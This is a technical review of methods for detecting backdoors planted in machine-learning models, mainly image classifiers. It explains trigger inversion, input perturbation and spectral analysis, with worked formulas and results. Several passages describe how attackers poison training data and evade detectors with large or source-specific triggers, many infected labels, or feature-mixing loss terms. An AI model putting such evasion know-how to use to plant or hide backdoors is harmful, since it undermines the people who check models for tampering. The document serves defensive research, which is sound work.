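# Backdoor detection by trigger inversion, input perturbation and spectral analysis, from classifiers to generative models

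## Backdoors and what a detector can examine

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or other feature the attacker chose. On other inputs the model behaves as expected, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which take an image and return a probability for each label in a fixed list. Newer kinds of model are vulnerable too. The review *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026) covers attacks on CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared vector space, and on LLaVA, which generates text from an image and a written instruction.

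The methods for finding backdoors also come mostly from image classification, and three from 2018 and 2019 set the pattern for later ones. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign a given label to any image, and treats an unusually small change as evidence of a backdoor. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends other images into an incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for outliers among the vectors that a network computes internally for its training examples. These methods are still used as baselines. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that STRIP was the second most popular.

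### A white square in the corner

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Suppose an attacker stamps a white square in the bottom right corner of some of the training images and changes their labels to 4. A network trained on these images together with the untouched ones still learns to recognise digits, because most of the labels are correct. It also learns to associate the square with the label 4, because nearly all the training images with the square have that label. After training, the network labels an image of a 7 correctly but changes its answer to 4 if the square is added.

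The white square is the trigger and the label 4 is the target. (For a model that does not classify, the target can be a sentence, an image or a vector.) Wang and colleagues built this backdoor with a 4 × 4 pixel square. Their network's attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, was 99.90% on stamped test images. The network classified 98.54% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.88% for a network they trained on clean data.

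The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Wang and colleagues used rates between 10% and 20% across their experiments, but much lower rates are enough. Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 of 50,000 digits, or 1.2%, and reached an attack success rate of 99.86%. The rate also depends on which images it is measured against. Tran and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned images to get close to 90% success on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. They report this as 5% of the single class that the poisoned images joined, which is about 0.5% of the whole training set.

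The square is the simplest case. Abad and colleagues list the main variations, several of which cause problems for the detectors discussed later. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct. A dynamic trigger differs from one input to the next. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, so the square might make the model classify a 7 as a 4 but have no effect on a 2.

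Two more terms concern the inside of the network. A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer turns the vector it receives into a new one:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the vector from the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and biases fixed by training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The vector $a_i$ is the layer's activation for that input. An encoder is a network, or the front part of one, that outputs such a vector rather than a label for other components to use. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training moves the vectors of matching image-text pairs closer together.

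### BadNets

The white-square attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues were worried about the supply chain. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download a network someone else has trained. In both cases, a stranger controls what goes into the weights.

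BadNets tests a single bright pixel as a trigger on MNIST, with all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases slightly lower. The paper concludes that checking accuracy on held-out data is not enough to detect the attack. It also trains a detector of US traffic signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they have a sticker on them. The detector did so for more than 90% of the stickered stop signs in the data. It also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

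Gu and colleagues' last experiment is the most relevant to encoders. They kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored US network, which act as a general feature extractor, and retrained the remaining layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when the trigger was present. So a backdoor can sit in a reusable component and carry over, in weakened form, to a task that the attacker never saw. They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that became active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that activations might reveal a backdoor.

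### Who trained the model, and what the defender has

Tran and colleagues assume that the defender trains the model on data from an outside source. The attacker can tamper with that data and may know the network's architecture and the training algorithm. Having trained the model, the defender can examine the data, the weights and the activations, but does not know which examples have been tampered with.

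Gu et al., Wang et al. and Gao et al. all assume that the defender receives a finished model. The attacker may have controlled the whole training process, including the loss function and the weights, and has no reason to hand over the poisoned data. Gao et al. conclude that methods that search the training set are useless here. The defender does have some clean samples, if only to check that the model works.

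Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, point out that this last assumption can fail, because a trustworthy clean set may not exist in practice or may itself be corrupted. A defender who scraped all the data from one doubtful source could still run spectral signatures, but would have no safe data for trigger inversion or input perturbation.

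Papers often describe access as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but these terms can be applied inconsistently, so it is safer to list what a method needs. Black-box is the clearest term, meaning that the defender can submit inputs and observe outputs. Abad and colleagues define white-box access as access to both the model and the training data, and grey-box access as anything between white-box and black-box. *STEP* (2026) defines white-box access similarly but classifies trigger inversion, the kind of search that Neural Cleanse performs, as white-box. Yet Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some correctly labelled samples, which would make it grey-box under either definition.

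### Models, inputs and training data

Detectors also differ in what they check. Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor. Input-level detection checks whether an incoming input carries a trigger, and *TED++* (2025) compares it to a firewall around a deployed model. Data-level detection identifies which training examples an attacker has poisoned. The terminology also varies between papers. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses "data-level" for both training examples and incoming inputs, and *TED-LaST* (2025) has a separate "label-level" category for methods that reconstruct triggers.

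| | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Model | Input | Data |
| Access to the model | Weights and gradients | Output probabilities | Activations of one layer |
| Clean samples | Yes, correctly labelled | Yes, a small held-out set | No |
| Training set | No | No | Yes, with its labels |
| When it runs | Before deployment | During use, on every input | After a first round of training |
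| What it returns | A verdict on the model, the suspected target label and a reconstructed trigger | A flag on the input | Training examples to remove before retraining |

Spectral signatures also requires an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, which the defender has to guess. A customer who can reach a model only through a service can run STRIP but not the others, and even STRIP fails if the service returns a label without probabilities.

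Results at one level can also be useful at another. Gao and colleagues note that if STRIP flags an input, the model probably has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues use their reconstructed triggers to build a filter for incoming inputs. But STRIP can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, while Neural Cleanse can detect one before the model is deployed.

Of the three methods, only spectral signatures is strictly "activation-based", though people sometimes apply the term to all of them. Neural Cleanse optimises over inputs. It uses gradients to adjust a candidate trigger until the model's output changes, then compares the sizes of the resulting triggers. Wang and colleagues use activations only afterwards, to filter inputs or prune neurons. They had considered searching the network's internal states for anomalies but decided against it because interpreting activations was still an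 open research problem. STRIP does not use the network's internal states, so Aseervatham and colleagues class it as input-based and keep "activation-based" for methods which assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the activations of some layer. The distinction matters when adapting a method to a new kind of model. A text generator has activations, as a classifier does, but it has no short list of labels for Neural Cleanse to go through.

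### Counting errors

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of backdoored items that it passes. Gao and colleagues call these the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate (FAR). FAR could also stand for "false alarm rate", which is the opposite error.

Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses a threshold. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses, and vice versa. When Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on digits with a square trigger, it missed 0.75% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 3%, and 1.85% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The defender has no triggered inputs to test on, so Gao and colleagues set the threshold from clean inputs alone, choosing a tolerable false alarm rate and accepting the miss rate that results. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high, because a service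 that handles a million clean inputs a day would flag 10,000 of them.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but the miss rate at the threshold a defender uses can still be high even when the AUC is high, especially if that threshold has to be strict.

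Model-level detectors are tested on whole models, which are expensive to train, so the samples tend to be small. Neural Cleanse detected all six backdoored models in its main test. That is a good result, but if those models were a random sample, it would still be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true miss rate as high as 39%.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change that makes an honestly trained model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor deliberately. Protecting a model against adversarial examples does not necessarily protect it against backdoors. Tran and colleagues explain that a network that resists small changes to its input can still respond to a trigger that sets a single pixel to an arbitrary colour, because that is a very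 large change by the usual measures.

Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks in two ways. An adversarial attack can succeed without modifying the model, and an adversarial change made for one image doesn't work on others, while a trigger works on arbitrary images. The first distinction holds up well. It also suggests that the "test-time backdoors" in *Meta-Research on Backdoors*, which involve no poisoned data and no change to the model's parameters, are better understood as adversarial examples, since the model contains nothing for a detector to find. The second distinction is weaker. Gu and colleagues had already mentioned universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that make a model misclassify many different images, and these exist in models that nobody has tampered with.

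Trigger inversion searches for one change that sends many inputs to a chosen label, but this search can also succeed on a clean model if the change is allowed to be large enough. Success therefore doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, so Neural Cleanse relies on how small the change is compared with those for other labels. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the true target and 23 labels that were not targets. Wang and colleagues explain that the 23 labels are more vulnerable than the rest, which means that the search found unusually small adversarial changes that lead to them. Aseervatham and colleagues warn that their own version of the optimisation may also yield adversarial noise, especially when the model is not robust. They replaced it with a heuristic that favours pixels that are influential and barely vary across the suspect images, as the pixels of a fixed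 stamp would.

More generally, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack, according to a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that NIST cites. If every photograph of a boat in a training set includes water, then water works much like a trigger for "boat", though nobody planted it. Every detector therefore needs an assumption about how planted features differ from natural ones. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. STRIP assumes that the trigger fixes the output whatever else the input contains (trigger dominance). The spectral signatures method assumes that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in activation space (latent separability).

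## Reverse-engineering the trigger: Neural Cleanse

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. In a clean digit classifier, it takes a large change to move every image into the region for the label 4, because a 7 and a 0 have to change in different ways to resemble a 4. A backdoor adds a shortcut. In the white-square network, the change required is never larger than the square. Wang and colleagues write this as

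$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ is the smallest change that makes the network assign label $t$ to every input, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger. The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on all inputs. The second is an assumption about attackers and networks: the trigger is small, and labels without a backdoor need much larger changes. Neural Cleanse can fail because one of the inequalities is false, or because its search doesn't find the smallest change.

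### Searching for the smallest stamp

The defender does not know the target, so the method treats each label in turn as the suspect. For each label it looks for a stamp with two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image of the same size as the input, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The stamped image is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m \cdot \Delta$$

calculated pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the pixel keeps its original colour, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. A white square needs only zeros and ones, but values in between make the formula differentiable, so an optimiser can adjust the mask gradually.

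The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $f(x')$ is the network's prediction, $y_t$ is the suspected label and $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives $y_t$ a high probability. The L1 norm $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4 × 4 square has a norm of 16. Minimizing the first term pushes the network's prediction on stamped images toward $y_t$, while minimizing the second keeps the stamp small.

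The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If it is too low, the search returns a larger stamp than necessary, and if it is too high, the stamp is small but ineffective. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the stamp sends more than 99% of the clean images to the suspected label. Every stamp then works about equally well, so the norms for different labels can be compared. They report that detection is not sensitive to the exact percentage.

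### The outlier test

After going through all the labels, the defender has one norm per label and needs to know whether any is abnormally small. An average would be a poor reference point, because the outlier itself distorts it. Neural Cleanse uses medians instead. If $n_i$ is the norm for label $i$ and $\tilde{n}$ is the median norm, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|n_i - \tilde{n}|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |n_j - \tilde{n}|}$$

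For normally distributed data, the constant 1.4826 turns the median deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives norms of 20, 82, 90, 95, 100, 104, 108, 111, 118 and 125. The median is 102, and the distances from it are 2, 2, 6, 7, 9, 12, 16, 20, 23 and 82. The median distance is 10.5, which multiplied by 1.4826 gives 15.57. The smallest norm is 82 below the median, so its index is 82 / 15.57 = 5.27 and the method flags its label.

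Now suppose the attacker used a larger trigger, so the first norm is 80 instead of 20. The median and scaled deviation stay the same, but the index falls to 22 / 15.57 = 1.41 and Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor. In this example, it would miss any trigger whose recovered norm is above about 71.

Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. This figure applies to a single label and assumes a normal distribution, so it is not the probability that the model has a backdoor. If the norms of clean labels were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the median, which is 0.2 labels out of 10 or 29 out of 1,283. A fixed threshold therefore gives more false alarms as the number of labels grows, unless the norms vary less at the low end than a normal distribution would.

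### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues built four of their six backdoored networks by poisoning the training data with a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image. These four were trained on MNIST, German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 labels) and two face-recognition datasets, YouTube Face (1,283 labels) and PubFig (65 labels). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognise 2,622 faces and come from an earlier attack that doesn't need the original training data. The attacker selects neurons in a trained network, computes a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the network so that these activations lead to the target label.

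All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. In the main experiments, the search used the training set, which a customer usually lacks, but the same separation appeared when it used only half of the test images.

The recovered triggers were less uniform:

| Network | Norm of original trigger | Norm of recovered trigger | Overlap in neurons |
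|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

The last column shows how much the original and recovered triggers overlap in the 1% of second-to-last-layer neurons that matter most for each, measured as intersection divided by union. In the first four networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. It was smaller because the search removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and because a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger. In the two Trojan networks, the recovered trigger was in a different place, looked different and activated mostly different neurons. Even so, every recovered trigger had a success rate above 97.5%.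 So a small recovered trigger is evidence of a shortcut, but it may not look like the attacker's trigger.

The method also flagged one clean label in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. A normal distribution would predict a similar number for YouTube Face, 29, but the clean YouTube Face network had no label above the threshold, so the normal distribution can't fully explain the false positives. Wang and colleagues consider them harmless because patching them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the defender intends to patch the model anyway, but a defender who wants to know which person the attacker meant to impersonate still has 24 candidates.

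### Cost

The search runs once per label. On YouTube Face, it took 14.6 seconds per label on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. For the larger Trojan networks, a full scan could take 17 days.

Wang and colleagues cut the running time by stopping the first search early. The ranking of labels by norm settles after a few iterations, and later iterations mostly refine the triggers. They stopped once the 100 labels with the smallest norms had become stable, which took 35 minutes. They then ran the full search on those 100 labels, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread of norms. This took another 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours. The infected label's index barely changed (3.92 against 3.91), and the number of falsely flagged labels fell from 23 to 9.

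*DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), replaces the separate searches with a single generator network that takes a label as input and produces a trigger for it. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on 10 labels, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on 1,000 labels and 9.7 times faster on 2,622.

### Backdoors that defeat the size comparison

Wang and colleagues tested five ways an attacker might evade their method. The first, replacing the white square with one of randomly coloured pixels, did not affect detection. The other four caused the method more problems.

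**Large triggers.** On GTSRB, the infected label no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how much of an image must change to make the model assign every input to a given clean label. It was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face, where the model has to tell 1,283 people apart, so these changes must be larger.

Wang and colleagues point out that people can spot a large trigger more easily. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) reply that nobody knows about the trigger until the attacker uses it, and by then its visibility may not matter much. They also found a much lower limit on the size of trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect. On a VGG19 network (a standard image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, it detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%,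 and none above that.

**Many infected labels.** The outlier test relies on most labels being clean. In the example above, suppose the attacker plants five backdoors and the norms are 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 104, 108, 111, 118 and 125. The median is now 63 and the scaled deviation is 66, so the smallest norm has an index of only 0.68, even though all five triggers are tiny. In the experiments, detection became very difficult on GTSRB when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The method still worked with up to 3 of 10 labels infected on MNIST and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

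The search still recovered triggers that looked like the originals in these cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the triggers by eye, or patch every label without waiting for the outlier test. When they patched every label in a GTSRB network with all 43 labels infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

When nine white squares in different positions all triggered the same GTSRB label, one run of Neural Cleanse found and patched only one of them. Three rounds of detection and patching reduced the attack success rate of each trigger to below 5%.

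**Triggers that work only on some classes**, called source-specific triggers, break the first inequality. The search looks for a stamp that works on nearly all images, so the stamp needs further changes to move images of the other classes, which raises its norm. Wang and colleagues propose running a separate search for every pair of source and target labels. This detected the one backdoor they tried it on, in MNIST, but it multiplies the running time by the number of labels, which would turn 5.2 hours on YouTube Face into about nine months. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce this factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they didn't test it.

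Chen and colleagues report further failures when Neural Cleanse had no clean images. They gave it the substitute images that DeepInspect, which assumes that the defender has no clean images, reconstructs from the model. Neural Cleanse then failed on GTSRB triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, and on MNIST when one trigger led to a random choice among three, five or seven labels. When clean images were available, they found the two methods comparable.

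### When the search finds something else

Even when a small trigger exists, the optimiser may not find it. The loss has many local minima, and the one the search reaches depends on its random starting point. Liu and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 network so that a yellow rectangle triggered the label "airplane". Neural Cleanse produced something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a pattern that seems to represent a wing the other 40%. For "deer", a label with no backdoor, it produced what looks like an antler.

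Wings and antlers are real features of their classes, and a network that has learned them well will respond to them on almost any background. If the search finds the wing and misses the rectangular trigger, the norm for "airplane" may look ordinary and the backdoor may go undetected. A clean class with a compact natural feature may also have a norm small enough to cause a false alarm.

Detection also depends on the number of clean images, because each one further constrains the stamp. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, Liu and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class. Many published models come with only about one sample image per class.

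Research summarised in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, partly explains why the search succeeds as often as it does. The output of a backdoored model often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. An approximate trigger therefore works nearly as well as the exact one, so gradient descent can succeed by finding any point in a broad region. This slow change results from how attackers have usually trained backdoors. A backdoor trained to respond only to a very exact trigger might be much harder to detect this way.

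### Adding constraints or clues: TABOR and ABS

*TABOR*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), keeps the search and changes what it rewards. Guo and colleagues looked at the stamps that Neural Cleanse's loss produced for clean labels in a traffic-sign classifier. Many were very large or consisted of scattered pixels, and some were compact but covered the sign itself. The stamp for the real target often covered the true trigger plus a margin around it. They added four penalties in response:

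- One penalises large masks, and also any colour in the pattern outside the mask.
- One penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered pixels.
- One blanks out the pixels under the mask and penalises the stamp if the network can no longer recognise the original object.
- One shows the network the stamp alone, without an image behind it, and penalises it if the output isn't the suspected label.

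They also replaced the norm in the outlier test with a score that combines the stamp's size and smoothness with three success rates: how often the stamp causes misclassification, how often the network is right when the stamped area is removed, and how often the important features alone give the expected result. The test still uses the median absolute deviation.

These penalties help to the extent that they match the attacker's trigger. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, reasoning that a trigger in the middle would cover the object. An attacker can ignore this restriction, for example by spreading a faint pattern over the whole image.

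ABS looks for backdoors by examining individual neurons. Liu and colleagues reason that a backdoor has to work through some neuron that raises the target label's output whatever the rest of the image contains. ABS varies each neuron's activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records how each label's output responds. It flags neurons that raise one label far more than any other on every sample image, because neurons for ordinary features tend to raise several labels at once. ABS then searches for an input pattern that drives a flagged neuron's activation into the range that raises the label. If it finds a pattern that sends all the sample images to the same label, it reports a backdoor.

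The trigger's size hardly matters in this procedure, and one image per label is enough, because the neuron has the same effect from any starting image. Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most settings across 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. They state two main assumptions, that each target has a single trigger and that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal it. If an attacker spreads the backdoor over several neurons that only work together, ABS has to search an enormous number of neuron groups.

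### Inversion in feature space

Some triggers cannot be described by a small, fixed mask $m$ and a fixed pattern $\Delta$, because they change many or all of the pixels in ways that depend on the image. As a trigger, Liu and colleagues used Instagram's Nashville filter, which makes a photograph yellowish and increases its contrast. The WaNet attack slightly warps the image, and input-aware attacks generate a different pattern for each image.

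Zhenting Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. It moves the size constraint from pixels to features. Because the trigger dominates the output, some activations should take particular values when it is present, while the rest can vary without changing the output. They checked this on CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor. In the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that contributed most to the backdoor, most triggered images had similar activation values, while clean images did not.

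FeatureRE splits the network at that layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into activations, and the second part, $B$, turns activations into a prediction. A backdoor then corresponds to the set

$$H = \{a \mid m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

where $m$ is now a mask over activations, $t$ gives the values they take under the trigger, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. The paper calls $H$ a hyperplane, though it usually fixes more than one coordinate. The search solves

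$$\min_{F,m}\ \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\ y_t\big)$$

for the activations $a$ of clean images. This is the stamping formula again, applied to activations. It overwrites a few of them with $t$ and checks whether the rest of the network outputs the suspected label.

On its own, this would be too easy. The search could choose activation values that no real image produces, and almost any network would give the suspected label for some such values. FeatureRE therefore also trains a function $F$, an image-to-image network, that has to produce the trigger in actual images. The values in $t$ are not free but are the average activations of the images that $F$ produces. Three constraints apply:

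$$\|F(X)-X\| \le \tau_1, \qquad \operatorname{std}(m \odot A(F(X))) \le \tau_2, \qquad \|m\| \le \tau_3$$

The first keeps the changed images close to the originals in mean squared error. This lets $F$ alter every pixel, as a warp or a filter does, provided the overall change is small. The second keeps the changed images close to $H$ by requiring their masked activations to be nearly the same. The third limits the mask, which selects the features that carry the backdoor, to a small part of the feature space, 5% by default. Neural Cleanse instead kept the number of altered pixels small.

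The algorithm alternates between updating $F$ and updating $m$, and adds a penalty whenever a constraint is broken. It reports a backdoor if overwriting the masked activations produces the suspected label more than 80% of the time. It doesn't compare labels with one another, so infecting several of them doesn't hide the backdoor. FeatureRE detected the backdoor in nine of ten networks where the trigger shifted every class to the next one. However, the defender has to set the thresholds in advance, and checking pairs of source and target classes is slow when there are many.

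Zhenting Wang and colleagues compared methods on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each attack, with ten clean images per class. The table gives the percentage of networks each method classified correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 95 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| Image filter | 83 | 60 | 55 | 93 |
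| Warping (WaNet) | 78 | 73 | 50 | 93 |
| Input-aware pattern | 58 | 55 | 50 | 95 |

All four methods do well on patches. On the other attacks, TABOR performs close to chance, as expected, since it was designed for compact shapes in corners. These results come from FeatureRE's own experiments, which ran the other methods at their default settings, so the exact gaps may overstate FeatureRE's advantage, but the pattern fits the assumptions behind each method.

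The new assumption can also fail. When Zhenting Wang and colleagues trained backdoored networks with an extra loss term that mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's accuracy dropped to 65%. The extra term also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. A buyer might notice the seven-point loss in accuracy, but only with a good idea of what the network should have achieved.

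*UNICORN*, by Zhenting Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), widens the search further by adding a learned transformation that converts the image into another representation, such as its frequencies, where the trigger may have a simple form. It optimises the mask, the pattern and the transformation together. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, its recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.60% across eight attacks and nine network architectures. This shows that the search finds working triggers in backdoored models, but it isn't a detection rate, because a search with this much freedom may also find working triggers in clean models.

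Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe BTI-DBF in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. The method first uses clean images to identify the features that the model relies on for ordinary classification, then looks for the trigger in the remaining features. This avoids having to guess what a trigger looks like, but it depends on the two sets of features being separable, and the attack on FeatureRE was designed to prevent that separation.

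### Using a recovered trigger

A defender who cannot replace a backdoored model can still use the recovered trigger, for example to filter inputs. Wang and colleagues find the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and reject any input that activates them strongly. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered inputs in the four networks with white-square triggers, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks, where the recovered trigger activated few of the same neurons as the original.

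Another option is to set those neurons to zero, which also depends on a good match. In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly succeeded.

Unlearning was more reliable. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for the small PubFig dataset), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained the network on the result for one pass. The original trigger's success rate fell to 6.70% or less in all six networks, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in the networks with white-square backdoors, so the drop in those networks came from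 the recovered trigger. In the two Trojan networks, clean images alone cut the success rate to 10.91% and 0%.

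## Perturbing the input: STRIP

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", needs only the model's output probabilities, not the gradients that trigger inversion uses. It alters each incoming image in many different ways and checks how the model's predictions change. An ordinary 8 with a 5 or a 0 laid over it no longer looks clearly like an 8, so the prediction should become less certain. If the 8 has a white square as its backdoor trigger and the square remains intact, the model keeps predicting the target label.

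### The algorithm

For each incoming image, STRIP does the following:

1. It draws $N$ images at random from a small set of clean ones.
2. It blends each of them with the incoming image by taking a weighted sum of their pixels, which gives $N$ damaged copies.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probabilities for all the labels.
4. It calculates the entropy of each copy's probabilities and averages the results.
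5. It flags the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

The entropy of copy $n$ is

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

where $M$ is the number of labels and $y_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$. The perturbation entropy of the incoming image is the mean over its copies:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

If the model splits its probability evenly between two labels, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.19 bits. The entropy is 0 when one label gets all the probability, and the maximum for ten labels is 3.32 bits.

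Gao and colleagues explain their method in terms of how much the predicted class varies between copies, but their formula measures the model's uncertainty about each copy separately. Suppose the model gives probabilities of (0.97, 0.03) for the first of two copies and (0.03, 0.97) for the second. The predicted label flips, yet the perturbation entropy is only 0.19 bits. Averaging the probabilities before taking the entropy would capture the flip and give 1 bit. The difference of 0.81 bits measures the disagreement between the copies, which STRIP omits.

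A clean image would therefore score low and cause a false alarm if the model classified its copies confidently but gave them different labels. The method could also miss a triggered image. If the model gave every copy a probability of 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for another, always the same two, the label would never change, but the score would be 0.97 bits, the average for clean images in one of the CIFAR-10 tests.

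The method still works in many cases because blending two photographs usually makes the model uncertain between their classes, so uncertainty and disagreement tend to rise together. They do so less on MNIST, where clean digits had an average score of only 0.196 bits. The model's predictions for blended digits were mostly confident but varied from blend to blend, so measuring the disagreement might have helped there.

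### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

Gao and colleagues set the threshold using the perturbation entropies of a set of clean images. They assume these entropies are normally distributed and take the percentile that matches the chosen false alarm rate.

On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. The paper gives 0.28, presumably because it used unrounded figures. For a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold drops to 0.20.

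The normal distribution is only an approximation, since entropy can't be negative. For the square trigger on MNIST, a false alarm rate of 0.05% would put the threshold below zero, so STRIP would never flag anything. A defender with enough clean images could avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting the threshold at the 1st percentile of those images' entropies.

STRIP's threshold is set separately for each model. Gao and colleagues see this as an advantage over the fixed cut-off of 2 in Neural Cleanse, because choosing a cut-off that suits all models requires training some clean and backdoored models for reference. Customers who outsource training may not be able to do this.

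### Results in 2019

Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 copies of each image. The table shows the results at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean entropy | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
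| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

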